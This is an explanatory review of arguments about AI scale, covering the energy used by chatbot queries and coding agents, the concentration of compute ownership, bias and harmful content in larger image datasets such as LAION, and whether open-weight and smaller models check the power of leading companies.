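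Supplying 3% of the world's electricity is feasible, so whether the growth is sustainable depends partly on where the electricity comes from. Varoquaux and colleagues note that Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would miss their climate targets because of AI's energy demands. Hausfather estimates that the emissions from his AI use would fall by about 90% on a largely clean grid. But many US developers plan to generate electricity at their data centres, and nearly three quarters of that planned capacity would run on natural gas.

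### The energy of a chatbot query

A common reply to worries about AI's energy use is that a single query uses very little. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) collects three estimates. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for the median text prompt to its Gemini app, Altman gave 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query, and Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh. A 10-watt lamp uses 0.3 Wh in just under two minutes.

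Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) reached a similar figure in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*. They estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per request for an efficiently run frontier model and found that some high-profile estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. The IEA report behind Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker's 1,000 TWh figure had used 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request.

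At these rates, even very wide use adds little to the total. If a billion people each made ten queries of 0.3 Wh a day, they would use about 1.1 TWh a year, or 0.2% of what data centres consumed in 2025. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI overview, says that a query uses less energy than many people fear. Masley, in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, argues that chatbots are not a serious climate issue at present, although he expects future AI to be a problem. Both were responding to public concern about chatbots, not to the paper. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker grant that one query may seem trifling, but they worry about the number of queries.

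Joshi, in *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact*, objects that companies release only the figures that suit them. Altman gave no method for his figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes idle machines or cooling. Google did explain its method, and the choice of method makes a large difference. Counting only the active AI chips would have reduced its figure to 0.10 Wh.

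Google's figure is also a median, which can stay the same while a few demanding tasks push up the total. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one uses 150 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is 1.74 Wh, about seven times as much.

### Agents

Such demanding tasks are becoming common because of AI agents, which plan a job, use tools, read the results and call the model again, often dozens of times. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that coding agents use far more tokens than chats about code, mostly because they read so much text.

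Hausfather gives the most detailed account of what this means for one person. He analysed eight weeks of his logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts triggered more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated that this used about 170 kWh of energy, or 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. The central estimate is about 600 times Google's figure for a chat prompt.

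The range is wide largely because AI companies do not disclose how much energy cache reads use. Cache reads made up 96% of the tokens, while the model's own output made up 0.4%. At each step the agent goes back over everything it has read so far, and in a cache read the server retrieves stored intermediate results instead of computing them again. Hausfather assumed that a cache read uses 10% of the energy of a fresh token, because Anthropic charges 10% of the price, and tried 1% and 25% as limits.

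*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites an analysis of GitHub Copilot's coding agent, in which the median request contained 68,000 tokens of context, about 63,000 of them from the cache. If reading a cached token takes 10% as much energy as reading a fresh one, Hausfather's figure, then reading this context takes as much energy as reading 11,300 fresh tokens, a sixth of the raw count. Comparing token counts alone would therefore greatly exaggerate the energy that agents use.

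Hausfather calls himself a heavier AI user than most. A year of use at his rate would consume about a tenth as much electricity as an average US household and cause about 2% as much greenhouse gas emissions as an average American. That is modest for someone who relies on agents at work, but the total would be large if everyone did the same. Bahi calculates that a billion people who each asked 20 short questions and delegated ten tasks to agents every day would use about 550 TWh a year, almost as much as Gartner projects for all data centres in 2026. The agent tasks would account for more than 99% of the 550 TWh.

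This calculation is only an illustration. Bahi took the 150 Wh per task from Hausfather's logs, so the calculation assumes that a billion people would give agents work as demanding as Hausfather's. It also leaves out future efficiency gains, which can be large. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025.

### Luccioni's estimates for closed models

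Luccioni's later work addresses the lack of data. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating the energy use of models that outsiders cannot measure. The researchers ran more than 2,400 tests on open models, varying the hardware and how servers grouped requests. They matched each closed model to open ones with similar observed performance, such as speed, and estimated its energy use from the measurements of those open models. For Gemini, they instead started from Google's published figure and simulated the uncertainty in their other assumptions, because no available tool can measure the energy use of Google's own chips.

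The researchers found that the energy used for the same task could vary more than 30-fold depending on the model. On average, the companies' top-tier models used nearly four times as much energy as their light ones. With the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat, and a heavy agent session used over 100 times as much.

Other studies also find that agents use far more energy, but the size of the gap depends on what they compare. In *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros*, Parolari (2026) reports on one such study from the South Korean university KAIST, whose authors note that costly GPUs stay on while an agent waits for its tools.

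| Source | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Oviedo and colleagues | Long reasoning and agentic queries with ordinary queries | More than 10 |
| Sustainable AI Group | Typical agentic session with typical chat session, same model | 27 |
| KAIST, reported by Parolari | Most demanding agentic queries with a chatbot | Up to 136.5 |
| The Climate Brink | One heavy user's average prompt with Google's median chat prompt | About 600 |

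CLEER's comparisons between models need some care because they show energy per token, not per problem solved. According to the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, every model receives the same number of tokens. Suppose a light model uses one unit of energy per attempt and a top model uses four. If the light model succeeds on the first attempt, choosing it saves three quarters of the energy. If it succeeds only once in five attempts and the top model always succeeds, the light model uses more energy per problem solved.

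The Sustainable AI Group also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. This does not necessarily contradict Google's 33-fold reduction, because Google's figure covers typical prompts in each period, answered by whichever model was in use, while CLEER holds the number of tokens fixed. And if a newer model uses the same energy per token but can solve harder problems, a smaller new model may well do the old model's work with less energy. CLEER's finding is evidence against the hope that the best models will come to use less energy on their own, but it does not show that a given ability takes as much energy as before.

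Saporiti (2026) stresses in *Energia, quanto consuma l'intelligenza artificiale?* that all these numbers are estimates, not measurements. Matching models by speed is a particular weakness because, as Adolf points out, the same model on the same chip can use ten times more or less energy per token, depending on how many people the server handles at once. Companies do not disclose that number for their closed models. Price is not a reliable guide to energy use either, since the cheaper model had the higher estimated use in about one in five of CLEER's comparisons. Boris Gamazaychikov, who founded the group with Luccioni, said in Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) that he hoped any company that thought the estimates were wrong would "prove it with some actual data".

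## Does scale concentrate power over AI and data?

Varoquaux and colleagues argue that scale concentrates power, in part because few organizations can afford the equipment. When they wrote, Nvidia's H100 chip cost up to $40,000, and training a large model could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Very few universities can pay that, while Meta alone spent an estimated $18 billion on GPUs in 2024. Varoquaux and colleagues cite research that links this inequality, known as the compute divide, to a decline in the share of purely academic teams working on the topics that need the most compute.

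Start-ups can raise more money than universities, but most have to rent their chips from large cloud companies. According to one estimate in the paper, up to 80–90% of what AI start-ups raise in early funding rounds goes to cloud providers. That money often came from cloud providers too, since three of them supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. If a cloud company invests $1 billion in a start-up that spends $800 million of it renting the investor's servers, the investor gets most of its cash back as revenue and still owns a share of the start-up.

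The large cloud companies also control much of the access to customers, because they can add AI models to contracts that businesses already have with them. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model risks competing with its supplier. Jasper, for example, sold a writing assistant based on OpenAI's GPT models before ChatGPT offered a very similar service.

The paper argues that the need to pay for scale influences which uses of their products companies allow. In 2024 OpenAI softened its ban on military uses, and it later partnered with the defence company Anduril. Varoquaux and colleagues attribute this to the search for revenue and to OpenAI's ties with Microsoft, which already worked with the US military. They point out that the public had no say in the decision.

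This last step is the weakest. OpenAI's policy change fits the explanation, but it is a single case, and companies that train no large models also sell to armed forces. The paper also cites an algorithm that the insurer UnitedHealth used to deny patients care, but this example has even less to do with scale, since nothing suggests that the algorithm needed a large model. The earlier steps, about who can afford compute and who rents it to whom, are easier to check.

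### Who owns the compute

Ownership of compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) also report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

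The companies that build the best models do not always own the chips they use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, but of the three, only Google owns most of the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%, but their share is growing. If it started at 20%, and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and Epoch AI doubts that the economy could support such growth for long.

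Anthropic's recent accounts show how far the compute divide has widened. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

Circular investment is also much larger than it was in 2023. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to paying at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. The total is about ten times what all AI startups raised in 2023. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) finds the same names among the company's suppliers, shareholders and lenders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can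 make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

It is less clear how much control this gives the suppliers. Google has an unusually strong position because it funds Anthropic, rents it chips and sells competing models. But Rijo also reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, and a supplier expecting more than $100 billion from one customer has good reason to keep that customer in business. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. That would make it less dependent on the cloud companies, but universities and small start-ups do not have that option.

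### What larger datasets contain

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker also argue that datasets get worse as they grow. The clearest evidence comes from LAION, a family of public datasets that pair web images with their captions. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared a version with 400 million pairs to one with 2.3 billion. Varoquaux and colleagues cite a related study that Luccioni co-wrote with the same group.

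Birhane and colleagues ran millions of captions from each dataset through a program that detects hateful, targeted or aggressive speech. It flagged 0.298% of the captions from the smaller dataset and 0.344% of those from the larger, an increase of about 15%, or at least 12% after allowing for sampling error. At these rates, the full smaller dataset would have about 1.2 million flagged captions and the full larger one about 8 million.

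They then tested two models with the same design and number of parameters, one trained on each dataset. Each model had to match each of 597 standardised portraits with one of eight labels: "human being", four animal labels, "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person".

| Result | Trained on 400 million pairs | Trained on 2.3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All faces labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
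| Black men's faces labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |
| Black women's faces labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark | 73.9% | 75.4% |

A developer who looked only at the last row would conclude that the larger dataset had simply produced a better model.

The experiment does not prove that size was the cause, because LAION's creators also loosened the filter that removed images whose captions matched them poorly, lowering the required score from 0.30 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the extra hateful text. The face test compared only one pair of LAION models. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a later study of 14 models, in which the larger dataset made some large models 65–69% more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals but made some smaller models less likely to do so.

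The paper also argues that datasets have become too large to audit. Storing and processing them takes more resources than most researchers have, so developers train models on material that nobody has properly documented. In 2023 a researcher reported child sexual abuse material in LAION, after developers had trained dozens of image generators on versions of it.

Outsiders could discover this because LAION was public. Birhane and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot examine the private datasets of companies such as Google and OpenAI. Size is also becoming less of an obstacle to audits, since *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* provides annotations for all 400 million pairs in that dataset. Secrecy may now be a greater barrier than size, and it is a more direct form of power, because the company that owns the data decides who can see it.

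On privacy, Varoquaux and colleagues argue that the demand for data encourages companies to record more of people's clicks, likes and searches. They note that targeted advertising brought in about 80% of Google's revenue and 90% of Meta's in 2022. Advertising therefore already gave both companies a strong reason to track people, and AI has added to it. The collected data may still strengthen their position, since a start-up can rent Google's chips but not its search records.

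### The argument that cheaper models catch up

If the benefits of scale diminish, the power it confers might diminish too. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson make this argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), in general terms and not as a reply to the bigger-is-better critique. All three work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Gundlach also led the experiments comparing the LSTM with the Transformer.

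They imagine two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on training a model. The "meek" developer never spends more than that, while the frontier developer spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from better hardware, which gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the frontier developer's 14-fold. The researchers convert compute into prediction error with a scaling law:

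L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the part of the error that no amount of compute can remove. With a starting point of 10^20 operations, which is what they assume $1,000 buys, the formula gives the following removable errors:

| Year | Frontier developer's budget | Meek model's error above 1.7 | Frontier model's error above 1.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
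| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap is largest after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the frontier developer keeps spending more. Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* puts the peak at roughly five years. The timing depends heavily on the exponent, and with the value from an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years.

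Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from real models. The gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best model available and the best one costing $0.50–1 per million tokens had narrowed quickly. But when they grouped models by parameter count, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, and they called those data inconclusive.

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker claim both that performance levels off with scale and that scale gives a few companies lasting power. These claims are hard to reconcile, because the more the benefits level off, the easier it should be for a university or start-up to build something nearly as good.

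In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a later paper by the MIT group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues show that whether the gap closes depends on how people measure ability. The gap always closes eventually on a measure with a maximum, such as a test score, but it can last forever or widen on a measure without one. Suppose a cheap model gets 99% of the steps in a task right and a frontier model gets 99.9% right. They differ by less than one percentage point per step. But if one mistake ruins the task, the cheap model has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and the frontier model has the same chance with 693 steps. Similarly, the gap in the table above is small by year 10, but the meek model's removable error is about seven times the frontier model's.

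Which measure matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a cheap smartphone can now defeat a world champion. A larger computer is therefore no use to somebody who only wants to beat people, but it still helps somebody who wants to beat other chess programs. Similarly, if a government contract goes to whichever AI model is best, a company with a tiny lead can win the whole contract. Fogelson and colleagues' own model also assumes that everyone benefits from better algorithms, though they acknowledge that companies can delay competitors by keeping methods secret.

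This would explain how the largest companies could keep their power despite diminishing returns. But critics of scale can use this explanation only if they accept that more compute continues to produce valuable gains, at least for long tasks and in competition. Otherwise, they have to show that the companies' power comes from something other than better models.

### Open models as a check on power

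In *Open (For Business)* (2023), Widder, West and Whittaker argue that the word "open", applied to AI, is often more of an aspiration or a marketing term than a technical description. The version they later published in *Nature*, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, adds that such claims often distract from the industry's concentration and rest on ideas wrongly borrowed from open-source software. Anyone with a laptop can change and run most open-source programs. An open-weight model is just as easy to copy, but offering a large one to millions of people takes a data centre, and training its successor takes even more compute.

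Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute, grants that open models are useful. A business can run one on its own machines to keep its data confidential, and researchers can inspect and adapt it. Signal uses a small open model to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them without the images leaving their phones. But she argues that open models still require huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, and do not challenge the largest companies' distribution networks, economies of scale or ability to set standards.

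The events of 2026 support her on infrastructure but suggest that she underrates competition. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 93 days behind the best proprietary models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a similar estimate from Mozilla, which also found the Chinese models much cheaper to use.

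People use open models for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They add that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service processed at the end of March. A customer who dislikes a leading company's prices or policies can therefore switch to an open model slightly behind the leading ones. This limits what the company can charge or demand, even if the customer still has to rent chips from a cloud provider.

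But this check could weaken. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have few chips of their own. Since November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. That month, The Business Times reported that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to such data centres entirely. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison. Any of these companies could also stop publishing its models' parameters.

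Comparisons like these also cover only released models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did that, open-weight models would seem to catch up with the public frontier while the leading companies moved further ahead in private.

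### Wider access and the risk of misuse

Some researchers worry more about powerful AI spreading than about a few companies controlling it. Lynch told Murray that broad access to strong models lowers barriers to innovation but makes "oversight and safety much harder". In the slides *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson notes that capable small models would give better tools to both developing countries and cybercriminals.

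Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 is about as capable in cybersecurity as the best closed models were half a year earlier. Bogaart and colleagues report that it can attack widely used software without human help. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some dangers depend on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold of ability. In those cases, restricting compute only delays the danger, because models trained with less compute will cross the same threshold later. A developer also cannot recall a model's parameters once other people have downloaded them.

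For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues see the frontier companies' temporary lead as a "governance window", in which governments can aim rules at a few organisations and those organisations can develop safety procedures before everyone has similar models. They add that small groups can also accumulate power during this period.

Varoquaux and colleagues consider that second possibility the greater danger. They argue that concentration worsens AI's other risks, from biased medical systems to the misuse of much more powerful future models, because it weakens the checks and balances that might restrain whoever is in charge. They also ask what such power could do under a more authoritarian government.

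The disagreement depends partly on who supervises the leading companies. Five developers are easier to inspect than 5,000, but only if someone outside them has the authority and information to inspect them. Without that oversight, concentration offers little of the safety its defenders expect. Spreading the technology does not provide this oversight either, because a hospital with its own open-weight model still cannot see what OpenAI is testing internally.

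The safety objection also applies less to the paper's proposal than to open-weight models in general, because Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker mostly recommend small models built for particular purposes. A model that outlines organs on a scan or makes predictions from a table is of little use to a hacker, however many people have a copy. The risk comes mainly from large, general-purpose open-weight models, which also put the most competitive pressure on the leading companies.
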